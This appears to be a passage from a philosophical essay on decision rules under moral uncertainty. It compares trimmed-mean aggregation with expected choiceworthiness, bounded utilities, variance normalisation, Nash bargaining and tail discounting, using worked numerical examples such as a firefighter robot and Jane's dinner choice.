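This happens because the rule removes different theories for different actions, and a lower evaluation from one theory can raise an action's score. If theory 1's evaluation of b were 0 instead of −1, it would lie between those of theories 2 and 3. The rule would then remove nothing from the list for b, and b would lose with a score of 5.32. At −1, theory 1's evaluation is at the bottom of the list, where the rule can remove it. Removing this number, which is well below b's average, raises b's score to 6.65.

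The reversal occurs only at cut-offs from 0.20 to just below 0.25. Below 0.20 the rule removes nothing from either list, and a wins 5.7 to 5.12. From 0.25 upwards it can also remove theory 2 from the list for a, which raises a's score to 7.6. Someone who fixed k at 0.22 beforehand would miss the problem, which they would probably notice if they tried several cut-offs.

Whole-theory trimming is safe if all theories have the same credence, because it then removes the same number of theories from each end of every list, and the averages for a and b cover the same positions. The three theories above could be split into twenty pieces with credence 0.05 each: four for theory 1, five for theory 2 and eleven for theory 3. At k = 0.22, the rule would remove four pieces from each end, and a would win by 6.17 to 5.57. A machine that acts for a city could get the same protection by treating each citizen's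 view as a separate theory with an equal share of the credence, instead of grouping citizens by the theory they support.

### Why exact trimming respects unanimity

In the example with k = 0.22, exact trimming scores a at 6.25 and b at 5.63, so it correctly chooses a. It makes the right choice whenever every theory rates a above b. One can prove this by placing the theories for each action on a line of length 1, as before.

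1. Pick any position p on the line for a, and call the evaluation there x.
2. The theories that rate a at x or lower fill the line at least as far as p, so their credences add up to at least p.
3. Each of these theories rates b lower than it rates a, and therefore below x. So theories with a total credence of at least p rate b below x.
4. These theories come first on the line for b, so the evaluation at position p on that line is also below x.

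The number for a is therefore higher than the number for b at every position. Exact trimming averages the positions from k to 1 − k for both actions, so a gets the higher score. The highest median also respects unanimity, because it compares the two actions at the middle position, where a is higher.

The proof also shows that if every theory prefers a to b by at least d points, a's score is higher by at least d. Adding d points to all of b's evaluations and repeating the steps shows this. In the example, the theories prefer a by 2, 0.5 and 0.1 points, so a must lead by at least 0.1, and it leads by 0.62.

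When all theories have equal credence, exact trimming resembles a family of rules that d'Aspremont and Gevers call weighted rank utilitarianism. These rules assign weights to positions in the sorted list rather than to particular people. Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest position, an ordinary sum weights all positions equally, and trimming gives no weight to the positions at either end. d'Aspremont and Gevers add that equity requires each position to have at least as much weight as any position above it. Trimming violates this condition because it gives the middle positions more weight than the lowest ones. If it were applied to people's welfare, it would ignore those who fare worst under each option, as long as they were few enough.

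### When only one theory has a preference

Unanimity applies only if every theory prefers a to b. Exact trimming can violate the strong Pareto principle, which requires a to be ranked above b even if only one theory prefers a, as long as no theory prefers b.

MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto for dinner and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case her choice doesn't matter morally. But she also finds it somewhat plausible that animal welfare does have moral value, in which case the risotto is better. It seems very clear to MacAskill and colleagues that choosing the foie gras would in some sense be inappropriate. The case is one of their two main reasons for thinking that there are norms for acting under moral uncertainty.

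Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.95 in the view that animals don't matter, which scores both meals at 0, and 0.05 in the view that they do, which scores the risotto at 0 and the foie gras at −100. With k = 0.1, exact trimming removes the −100 and scores both meals at 0, so it gives Jane no reason to prefer either. MEC scores the risotto at 0 and the foie gras at −5, so it favours the risotto. If Jane's credence that animals matter were 0.20, exact trimming would score the foie gras at −12.5 and favour the risotto too.

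If MEC were used to break ties, Jane would choose the risotto at any credence above zero. This works well here because the tie is exact. When no theory rates a below b, exact trimming at worst ties the two, because the steps of the proof show that a's number is at least as high as b's at every position.

Whole-theory trimming can do worse. Take the three theories from the example with k = 0.22 and let theories 2 and 3 be indifferent.

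| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −1 |
| Theory 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Theory 3 | 0.55 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The only theory with a preference favours a. But the rule removes that theory from the list for b and keeps it in the list for a, so b wins by 6.65 to 5.32 after rescaling. A tie-breaker would not help, because the scores are not tied.

### Could there be a good reason to override unanimity?

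The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that even weak Pareto can conflict with individual rights. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two people called Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does. If each man may decide whether he himself reads it, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto makes the ranking circular.

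Sen's argument concerns people's wishes about each other's private lives, and it has some force if a machine's credences represent the wishes of a public. It has much less force against unanimity among moral theories. A theory that recognises a right to choose one's own books would already take that right into account when rating the options. If it still rates a above b, the right gives no further reason to choose b. Moreover, when whole-theory trimming violates unanimity, it does not do so to protect anyone's rights.

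Szabo and Modgil offer a defence closer to the present subject by proving that MEC itself can violate unanimity if credences differ between actions, as they do after the adjustments for context described earlier. In their example, the robot in the burning hospital has very little computing power. Its credence is 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which gives 1 to the insulin room and 0 to the patient's room, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which gives them 4 and 3. Both theories therefore rank saving the insulin higher.

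Act utilitarianism has to calculate the consequences for both rooms, which this robot does badly, so Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence by 0.1 for each room. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that settles its evaluation of the patient's room without any calculation, so its credence there stays as it is. It has no rule for the insulin and has to calculate, so its credence for that room is also multiplied by 0.1. After rescaling, the credences in act and two-level utilitarianism are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, and about 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room:

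- insulin room: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- patient's room: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin.

Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted a larger share of its female applicants than of its male ones, but the university as a whole admitted a larger share of the men, because women applied more often to departments that turned most people away. The theories are like the departments, and the rooms are like the men and women. The theory that gives high numbers has most of the weight for the patient's room, and the theory that gives low numbers has most of the weight for the insulin room.

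They conclude that the violation is a sign that methods that ignore context leave something out, rather than a defect. This is partly right, because the robot's numbers for the insulin depend on its guess that the blockade will last. If that guess is wrong, utilitarians of either kind might prefer to save the patient, so the two theories' agreement depends on a calculation that nobody should trust.

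The way the weights produce the result is less convincing. The insulin room scores 2.2 with or without the adjustment, even though both evaluations of that room are unreliable. The adjustment raises the score of the patient's room from 1.2 to 2.61 by moving weight from a theory that gives it 0 to one that gives it 3. If two-level utilitarianism gave the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, instead of 4 and 3, it would still prefer the insulin by one point, but the insulin would win by 1 to 0 in the same circumstances. So the reversal depends on reliability and also requires one theory to give both rooms higher numbers than the other theory does.

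Even if one accepts the defence, it does not apply to trimming. Szabo and Modgil lower a theory's weight for an action when they have a reason to distrust its evaluation of that action. Trimming cancels the weight because of where the theory's number falls in a list and how much credence the theory has. In the example with scores of 5.7 and 6.65, theory 1 counts towards a but not b, though nobody has found a reason to think it less reliable about b. Its position at the end of the list does not seem a good reason for distrust, since its −1 is only half a point from theory 2's −0.5, while the 9.9 that the rule keeps is more than ten points from both.

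Their theorem does not cover trimming directly either, because it requires every credence to be above zero, and trimming reduces some to zero. It does cover someone who first adjusts her credences to the circumstances and then trims. The theorem applies to a rule if, whenever some theory's number for one action exceeds the same or another theory's number for a second action, some choice of weights makes the rule rank the first action above the second. The rescaled trimmed mean meets this condition because, if one theory has nearly all the credence for an action, its number becomes the action's score, and one can choose a different theory for each action.

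Even exact trimming can violate unanimity in this situation, because the proof that it respects unanimity requires each theory to have the same credence in both lists. With the adjusted credences in the hospital case and k = 0.1, exact trimming scores the insulin room at 2.125 and the patient's room at 2.886, so it violates unanimity just as MEC does.

### How an indifferent theory can decide

With fixed credences, a theory that rates two actions equally does not affect the choice between them under MEC, because it adds the same amount to both totals. Under the trimmed mean, such a theory can determine which action is chosen. In the following case, the indifferent theory gives both actions the value x.

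| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low theory | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| High theory | 0.45 | 100 | 101 |
| Indifferent theory | 0.10 | x | x |

The low theory scores a one point above b, and the high theory scores b one point above a. The theories have equal credence, so MEC ranks a and b equally whatever x is. Exact trimming with k = 0.1 gives three different answers, depending on x.

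| Value of x | Action a | Action b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 44.31 | 44.19 | a |
| 50 | 50.44 | 50.44 | tie |
| 1,000 | 56.69 | 56.81 | b |

If x is very high, trimming the top of both lists removes only the indifferent theory. The high theory then keeps its full weight, while the low theory loses 0.10 at the bottom, so b wins. If x is very low, the low theory keeps its full weight and the high theory loses 0.10, so a wins. Whole-theory trimming gives a tie in all three cases because the low and high theories are too large to remove. If each were split into nine theories with a credence of 0.05 apiece, whole-theory trimming would make the same choices as exact trimming.

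MEC has this property, which social choice theorists call separability. It requires that people who are indifferent between all the options, however well or badly off they are, have no influence on how the others' preferences are combined. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this has a practical advantage, since one need not worry much about exactly who belongs to the society as long as everyone with an interest in the decision is included. Under the trimmed mean, it could matter whether the robot's public includes the residents of a neighbouring town, even if none of them minds which room the robot enters.

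D'Aspremont and Gevers note that a rule must be separable if its ranking never changes when a constant is added to all of a person's evaluations, even if the constant differs from person to person. Exact trimming is not separable, so adding such constants to the theories' evaluations must sometimes change its ranking. It therefore depends on comparisons of levels between theories.

The trimmed mean generally requires comparisons of both levels and differences, but some other rules require only one of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding up people's welfare requires only comparisons of differences, while maximin requires only comparisons of levels. The highest median also requires only comparisons of levels, at least if one never has to average two middle numbers. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues set aside comparisons of levels and use "comparable" to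 mean that theories' differences can be compared, which is enough for MEC but not for the trimmed mean.

If levels cannot be compared, the number x in the example is arbitrary. Even zero, which may seem natural for a theory that doesn't address the decision, such as a code of religious ritual applied to a fire, is arbitrary, because whether it is high or low depends on how one writes down the other theories. In the table, their numbers run from 0 to 101, as they might if one counted the good that each action does, and action a wins when the indifferent theory is at zero. If one subtracts 200 from all the numbers of the low and high theories, as one might do to count the harm that remains, every difference stays the same. But the indifferent theory's zero is now at the top of both lists, so action b wins, even though the person deciding has learned nothing new about morality or the two actions.

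Discarding indifferent theories before trimming would not fully solve this problem. It restores the tie in the example, which has only two actions. With more actions, a theory may be indifferent between a and b but not between a and c, so comparisons would use different sets of theories, and the results might not form a single ranking. The remedy also fails if a theory is only nearly indifferent. A theory with a credence of 0.10 that assigns 1,000 to a and 999.999 to b still prefers a, so the remedy does not discard it. Exact trimming then removes both numbers from the top, and b wins by 56.81 to 56.69, whereas MEC would choose a.

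## Comparison with expected-value rules and other ways to limit extreme theories

With fixed credences, MEC respects unanimity, and indifferent theories do not affect it. Someone who gives up these advantages for the trimmed mean should get better decisions in return. Three cases that Baker uses to discuss MEC help show when this would happen.

### Three cases

The first is the earlier choice between an awkward truth and a convenient lie. Kantian ethics, with a third of the credence, gives the truth 10 and the lie −100, and utilitarianism gives them 1 and 2.

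In the second case, a person is almost certain of a moderate theory, which assigns 10 to action a and 5 to action b. She has a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory that assigns 5 to a and 1,000,000 to b. In the third case, the stakes are high on both sides. A theory with a credence of 0.49 assigns 100,000 to a and 0 to b, and a theory with a credence of 0.51 assigns 0 to a and 10,000 to b.

The table applies five rules to these cases, with k = 0.1 for the trimmed mean. The winner's score comes first in each bracket.

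| | Truth or lie | Fanatical theory | High stakes on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | truth (4 to −32) | b (15 to 10) | a (49,000 to 5,100) |
| Whole-theory trimming | truth (4 to −32) | a (10 to 5) | a (49,000 to 5,100) |
| Exact trimming | truth (3.63 to −27.75) | a (10 to 5) | a (48,750 to 5,125) |
| Highest median | lie (2 to 1) | a (10 to 5) | b (10,000 to 0) |
| Maximin | truth (1 to −100) | tie (5 to 5) | tie (0 to 0) |

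Baker thinks that option a is the right choice in both the second and third cases. By this standard, MEC gets the second case wrong and the highest median gets the third wrong. The two versions of the trimmed mean get both cases right, and they also recommend telling the truth in the first case, where much more is at stake for the Kantian.

In the first and third cases, every theory has at least a third of the credence. Whole-theory trimming cannot remove any of them, so it gives the same scores as MEC. Exact trimming changes the scores slightly but not their order. In the second case, the fanatical theory has far less credence than k and is at one end of both lists, so trimming removes it. As a rule of thumb, the trimmed mean works like MEC among theories with more credence than k and ignores the extreme evaluations of theories with less. There are exceptions because, with three or more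 theories, one with less credence than k can still affect which of the other evaluations count.

### Stakes and credence

Szabo and colleagues describe fanaticism as too much sensitivity to stakes and too little to credence. They argue that less fanatical rules respond less to stakes and more to credence. They concede that the highest median may go too far in this direction, so they expect a trimmed mean with a moderate k to be the best compromise. The third case supports them, because under the median a lead of two percentage points in credence outweighs a tenfold difference in stakes.

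MEC responds to every change in credence, however small, so it is misleading to say that the less fanatical rules respond more to credence. If the fanatical theory's credence in the second case rises ten-thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.1, the trimmed scores are still 10 and 5. The median is the same whether a theory has 51% or 99% credence. Unlike MEC, the trimmed mean and the median set a level of credence below which high stakes cannot make up for low credence, at least when there are only two theories.

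Baker doubts that any rule that maximises an expectation can respond to stakes without being fanatical, and he suggests that a theory with an entirely different structure might do better. The trimmed mean changes the structure only slightly, since it still takes an average but leaves out part of the credence. This is enough to handle his three cases, but it has drawbacks in others.

### The loss of caution

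Suppose someone has a credence of 0.08 in a theory on which eating meat is gravely wrong, and the rest of her credence in a theory on which it is slightly good because she enjoys it.

| | Gravely wrong (0.08) | Slightly good (0.92) | MEC | Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −1,000 | 1 | −79.08 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She abstains under MEC but eats the meat under the trimmed mean. Under the trimmed mean, she would still eat it if the first theory gave it −1,000,000.

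MacAskill and colleagues compare a choice of this kind with that of Julia, a driver who could get to work a little earlier by speeding round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road, but by both common sense and expected value she should slow down, because she might severely injure someone. If moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as factual uncertainty, a person who thinks that animals probably don't matter should still choose the vegetarian dinner. A defender of the trimmed mean therefore has to explain why people should ignore an 8% risk of a grave moral wrong when they clearly shouldn't ignore an 8% risk of hitting a pedestrian.

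Hedging is one of the main attractions of MEC, and the trimmed mean preserves it only among theories with enough credence. The doctor who split the drug between a human and two chimpanzees would still split it under the trimmed mean, because she gave her two moral views equal credence and neither credence is small enough for the view to be removed. But suppose her credence that the chimpanzees count as much as a human is only 0.08. Splitting the drug then has an expected choiceworthiness of 107, compared with at most 100 for giving everything to the human. Under the trimmed mean, giving everything to the human scores 100 and splitting scores 99, so she would leave the chimpanzees untreated for a gain of one point.

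MacAskill and colleagues report that Ted Lockhart used an argument from moral risk to conclude that most of the debate about the morality of abortion is unnecessary for practical purposes. Other philosophers think such conclusions are a reason to reject the cautious principle behind them. Brian Weatherson distrusts anyone who, like Pascal, expects us to act on a view as soon as we admit it might be true.

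Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, object that MEC leaves people too little freedom. In their example, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in its path, but you would lose your legs. You are confident in common-sense morality, on which the sacrifice is admirable but optional. You also have some credence in a theory on which refusing would be seriously wrong. If common-sense morality assigns both actions the same value, MEC requires the sacrifice, however small your credence in the demanding theory.

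With k = 0.1, exact trimming avoids this result. If the demanding theory has a credence of 0.08, trimming removes it and the two actions tie, so you may do either. The same kind of tie looked like a mistake when Jane chose between foie gras and risotto, probably because she would have lost nothing by being cautious, while here you would lose your legs. But this freedom ends abruptly once the theory's credence exceeds 0.1. If the credence is 0.12 and the theory gives refusing −1,000 and the sacrifice 0, refusing scores −25 and you have to give up your legs. Kaczmarek and Lloyd want how much freedom a person has to depend on their credence in theories that grant it. They propose a modified MEC that distinguishes how strongly reasons require an action from how strongly they justify it.

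MacAskill and colleagues reply to such complaints that MEC is less demanding than it seems. Their example is Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Someone who rejects the argument should also count her own reasons for keeping the money. They estimate that keeping it if Singer is right is at least ten times, but perhaps less than a hundred times, as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. Under MEC, a person with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's view should then give, and a person with less than 1% may keep her money. Between 1% and 10%, the answer depends on the exact stakes. Under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1, a person with a credence of 5% keeps the money whatever the stakes.

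MacAskill (2019), who supports MEC, admits in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that following a very high-stakes version of a theory on a very small credence might be fanatical, depending on one's exact credences. This suggests that the trouble in the meat example is partly the choice of k. It seems sensible to ignore a theory with a credence of one in a million but reckless to ignore one with 8%, and a cut-off of 0.1 treats them alike. With k = 0.05, she should abstain under both versions of the trimmed mean. A lower cut-off keeps more of MEC's caution but gives less protection against extreme theories.

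If we kept all of MEC's caution, we would also have to keep its fanaticism. Baker points out that research into high-stakes theories would then become a top priority. We would look for theories with ever larger infinities at stake, and the search would take us from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

When credences represent shares of a society, the rule's loss of caution means that minorities lose protection. Suppose a machine plans the meals in a city's schools, and 8% of the residents think that eating meat is gravely wrong. The rule drops their evaluation of the meat dishes but may still count their evaluation of a soup they don't feel strongly about, just as it dropped the strict theory's ban on lying but counted its score for silence. A minority of up to k therefore loses its say over the very options it objects to most. Constitutions, by contrast, usually protect minorities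 where a majority could wrong them most seriously.

Szabo and colleagues would presumably answer that the other 92% would not accept a machine that let so few people decide what everyone eats. This is a fair point about trust, but it is weaker if the majority only slightly prefers meat.

### Limiting the stakes

Instead of removing theories with little credence, one can limit how much any theory can have at stake. Baker considers a rule that converts each evaluation x into a utility before averaging:

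U(x) = 100 · tanh(x/100).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, hardly changes small numbers and compresses large ones. Here it keeps all utilities between −100 and 100. An evaluation of 5 remains about 5, while 1,000,000 becomes 100. In the case with the fanatical theory, option a now wins by 9.97 to 5. The rule also chooses the truth over the lie, by 3.99 to −24.05. It keeps the caution about eating meat that the trimmed mean loses, since eating meat scores −7.08 and abstaining scores 0.

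It fails in the case with high stakes on both sides. Both 100,000 and 10,000 become 100, so the tenfold difference disappears and b wins by 51 to 49. Baker considers this the wrong choice. He grants that a different function would correct this verdict, but any bounded function hides large differences in stakes when the numbers are close to the bound.

The firefighter robot is an even clearer example. Deontology's evaluations of −10,000 and −1,000 both become about −100, so its preference for the right room almost disappears. The robot would go left even if deontology had 99.9999% of the credence.

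If we widen the bound by replacing both hundreds in the formula with 100,000, the rule gives the verdicts that Baker favours in the second and third cases and still chooses the truth in the first. But if the stakes in the third case were a hundred times as high, it would choose b again, so we have to choose the width of the bound much as we have to choose k. Under the wider bound, a theory with a credence of one in a million can shift the difference between two actions by at most 0.2 points, and this limit rises steadily with the theory's credence. Whole-theory trimming leaves the stakes of theories above k unchanged, but the influence of an extreme theory jumps when it passes the cut-off.

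One could also try to put the bound into the theories themselves by insisting that no acceptable moral theory has unlimited stakes. Baker replies that some theories plainly do. According to total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, no matter how many there already are. Someone can invent a bounded rival to this theory, but as long as she has any credence in the original, MEC has to include it. (He adds that a person may also be unsure whether to use a bounded function at all, which is a form of uncertainty about the rule itself.)

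Another proposal is to exclude theories that we know to be false, even if we give them some credence. Baker objects that there are high-stakes theories we don't know to be false. If we multiply all of a moral theory's evaluations by a million, the new theory makes the same recommendations for the same reasons, so no example or argument about those recommendations or reasons can show that the new theory is false and the original true. The trimmed mean doesn't require such knowledge because it removes extreme evaluations when the credence behind them is low. However, a theory has infinitely many multiples, and the combined credence in the large ones could exceed k.

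### Putting theories on a common scale

The trouble with an extreme theory may also lie in how we compare it with other theories. MacAskill and colleagues return to Doug, who can save ten lives with a lie but has 1% credence in absolutism. The usual comparison assumes that saving a life matters equally under absolutism and utilitarianism, which makes lying infinitely bad under absolutism. We could instead assume that a lie is equally bad under both theories. Lives would then matter infinitely less under absolutism than under utilitarianism. On this scale, the lives Doug can save count 99 times as much under utilitarianism as his lie does under absolutism.

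Doug should therefore lie if his credence in utilitarianism on the second scale is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. A credence of about 0.01% is enough. Most people will like this answer, but a tiny credence still decides the matter, and this time it happens to favor saving lives.

Statistical normalisation goes further and sets the scale without regard to the stakes under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend a version called variance voting for theories that cannot be compared. It stretches or compresses each theory's evaluations until their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 1, and then applies MEC. This aims to give equal influence to theories with equal credence. It would also stop an extreme theory from dominating the decision, because its evaluations would be no more spread out than any other theory's.

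If there are only two actions, normalisation puts a gap of exactly two points between them for every theory that ranks one above the other, so the action with more credence behind it wins. In Baker's three cases, normalisation therefore selects the same actions as the highest median, including the lie in the first case and b in the third.

Baker rejects normalisation because it hides real differences in stakes. He imagines a person who divides her credence equally between Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that is based on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski* and advises its followers to take it easy. She should surely spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence. The trimmed mean keeps the difference in stakes, because both views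 have far too much credence for it to remove either.

The result also depends on the measure of spread, and a poor choice can produce fanaticism. Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues apply this to Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The absolutist theory puts almost every action at the top or bottom of its scale, with lying at the bottom. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad under absolutism as those ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie should then refuse to lie even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Variance voting reduces the problem because it gives theories equal variance instead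 of equal range, so a theory that puts almost everything at the two ends of its scale ends up with a smaller range.

Normalised scores can also depend on which actions are available. Suppose the firefighter robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and it could also stay in the hallway and save nobody. This third option scores −3 under utilitarianism and −10,000 under deontology, which is also deontology's score for the left room. Neither theory recommends staying in the hallway. The table shows the normalised gap between the left and right rooms under each theory.

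| | Two rooms only | Two rooms and the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (0.6), in favour of the left room | 2 | 1.22 |
| Deontology (0.4), in favour of the right room | 2 | 2.12 |
| Gaps weighted by credence | 1.2 to 0.8 for the left room | 0.85 to 0.73 for the right room |

The robot goes left if its only options are left and right, but goes right if it could also stay where it is. Adding the third option spreads out utilitarianism's evaluations, so normalisation shrinks the difference between its evaluations of the rooms.

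MacAskill and colleagues are aware of this problem. Calculating the variance over all conceivable actions would avoid it, but nobody can list them, so they tentatively prefer to use only the available ones. They add that the method is meant to give a reasonable decision when no true comparison exists, not to measure how much is really at stake.

Trimmed scores avoid this problem because an action's score depends only on the numbers that the theories give to that action. Adding or removing other actions cannot change it. With these credences, both the trimmed mean and MEC send the robot right, whether or not it could stay in the hallway.

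### Sharing out influence

Another approach gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence. In the moral parliament, which Baker mentions, imaginary delegates for each theory debate and bargain over what to do. A theory with 1% of the credence has 1% of the delegates, however high the stakes are according to that theory.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from a simpler idea, which is to divide money in proportion to one's credences. Suppose a donor wants to give away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. If she has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming and 40% in the one that favours soup kitchens, she could divide the money 60 to 40. They think many people would find this natural, and they note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna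 appear to distribute billions of dollars in a similar way. MEC rarely recommends such a division. If a dollar for the favoured cause is five times as valuable as a dollar for the other according to each theory, both MEC and the trimmed mean recommend giving everything to deworming.

Dividing the money among theories in proportion to the donor's credence in them limits the influence of an extreme theory. According to a religion that promises to save souls from eternal damnation, saving a soul may be astronomically more important than saving a life. But if the donor's credence in the religion is one in a thousand, it receives only a thousandth of the money.

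Many decisions are harder to divide, and sometimes dividing would be foolish. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let representatives of the theories make deals, as if in a market. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already explored bargaining between theories, using the work of the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, Nash's solution is the action a that maximises

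(t₁(a) − t₁(d)) × (t₂(a) − t₂(d)),

where d is what happens if the representatives fail to agree. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal.

In one of their examples, giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. If you block neither, some of each survive. You give equal credence to Singer's view, on which a canary matters as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which it matters a quarter as much.

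| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

If the representatives cannot agree, a coin toss decides which of them gets their way. The toss is worth 15 on average to Singer's representative and 7.5 to Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so both accept it. MEC and the trimmed mean instead choose saving the canaries, which scores 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither.

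If we multiply all of Kagan's numbers by 1,000, MEC and the trimmed mean switch to saving the giraffes, because Kagan's view has too much credence to trim and now has much more at stake. The bargain does not change, because Nash's product becomes 1,000 times as large for every option and the same option still has the highest product. Bargaining thus limits extreme theories whatever their credence, and it does not require us to compare evaluations across theories.

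But it also ignores real differences in stakes, as normalisation does. When two theories recommend opposite things and no third option suits both, there is nothing to bargain over. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence, or choosing the option most likely to win that lottery. (One of them finds the lottery plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.) The second method follows the majority in all three of Baker's cases and chooses b in the third. A lottery would give the fanatical theory in the second case a one in 100,000 chance of winning.

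Bargaining takes better account of stakes when there are several decisions to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism, under which the second decision matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the first does. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each prevails on the decision that matters more to it, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. A minority view that eating meat is gravely wrong could similarly give up some influence elsewhere in return for vegetarian meals. Under the trimmed mean, it loses its influence on decisions about meat and may keep it on questions that matter less to it.

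Jenny's result depends on treating her two decisions as one. If she takes them separately, she can't balance a concession to one theory against a concession to the other, and each decision is a coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together all the choices she can make now, which would include both of these but not the rest of her life.

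The trimmed mean has the same problem, but MEC does not, at least if each theory's value for two actions together is the sum of its values for each. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.08 in a theory that gives eating meat −1,000 and another 0.08 in a theory that gives flying −1,000. Otherwise, every theory gives each activity 1 and avoiding it 0. If she makes the decisions one at a time with k = 0.1, the rule removes the only objection each time, so she eats meat and flies. If she makes them together, the two theories that object to doing both have a combined credence of 0.16, so the rule cannot remove them both. Doing both then scores −85 under whole-theory trimming and −73 under exact trimming. Doing only one scores 1, so she should either eat meat or fly, but not both. Under MEC, she should do neither, whether she makes the decisions separately or together.

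## Objections from decision theory to ignoring the extremes

Philosophers have raised many objections to tail discounting, which applies to gambles the way exact trimming applies to moral theories. If the two rules have the same structure, one can replace outcomes with theories in each objection and check whether it still holds.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, define tail discounting for a gamble whose outcomes have known probabilities. Given a small probability ε, an outcome is in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is less than ε, and in the upper tail if the chance of getting it or something better is less than ε. An outcome that straddles the edge of a tail belongs partly to that tail. The gamble's value is its expected value given that neither tail occurs, and the tails only break ties.

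Exact trimming does the same with credences in place of probabilities and k in place of ε. The two rules differ only in the tie-breaker, and using MEC to break ties removes that difference. Beckstead and Thomas say that their objections also apply to the simpler version, which gives the tails no weight at all.

Both rules are rank-dependent, which means that the weight of an evaluation depends on its position in the sorted list. Let p be the total credence of the theories that give an action a certain number or more, and define a weighting function r:

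- r(p) = 0 if p is at most k
- r(p) = (p − k) / (1 − 2k) if p is between k and 1 − k
- r(p) = 1 if p is at least 1 − k

The function r is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. The weight of an evaluation is r of the credence at that level or above, minus r of the credence strictly above it. For action a in the example with five theories, k = 0.1 gives the following weights.

| | Evaluation | Credence at this level or above | r | Weight |
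|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Theory 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 | −5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Theory 1 | −1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 3.63, as before. If r(p) were p, the rule would be MEC. The philosopher Lara Buchak uses such functions to represent attitudes to risk, but her formal theory requires r to rise everywhere, which rules out the flat parts. Whole-theory trimming has no fixed function of this kind, because the weight it gives to a stretch of credence depends on how many theories that stretch is divided among.

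*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) proposes capping the extremes instead of removing them. Outcomes in the upper tail count as only as good as the best outcome outside it, and those in the lower tail as only as bad as the worst outcome outside it. Capping has little advantage for moral theories. With a cap at 10% of the credence on each side, b still wins the example with the generous, austere and extreme theories, by 55 to 46. And once deontology's credence passes 0.10, its evaluations set the cap, so they count in full and the robot's scores jump as they do under whole-theory trimming.

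### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then offers to exchange that for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

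Such a series shows that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough prize is better than any sure thing. On a timid theory, there is a point at which lowering the probability slightly is not worth it, however much larger the prize becomes. On a non-transitive theory, every exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. These are the only options because if each exchange is an improvement and improvements add up, the last ticket must be better than the first, which is the reckless conclusion.

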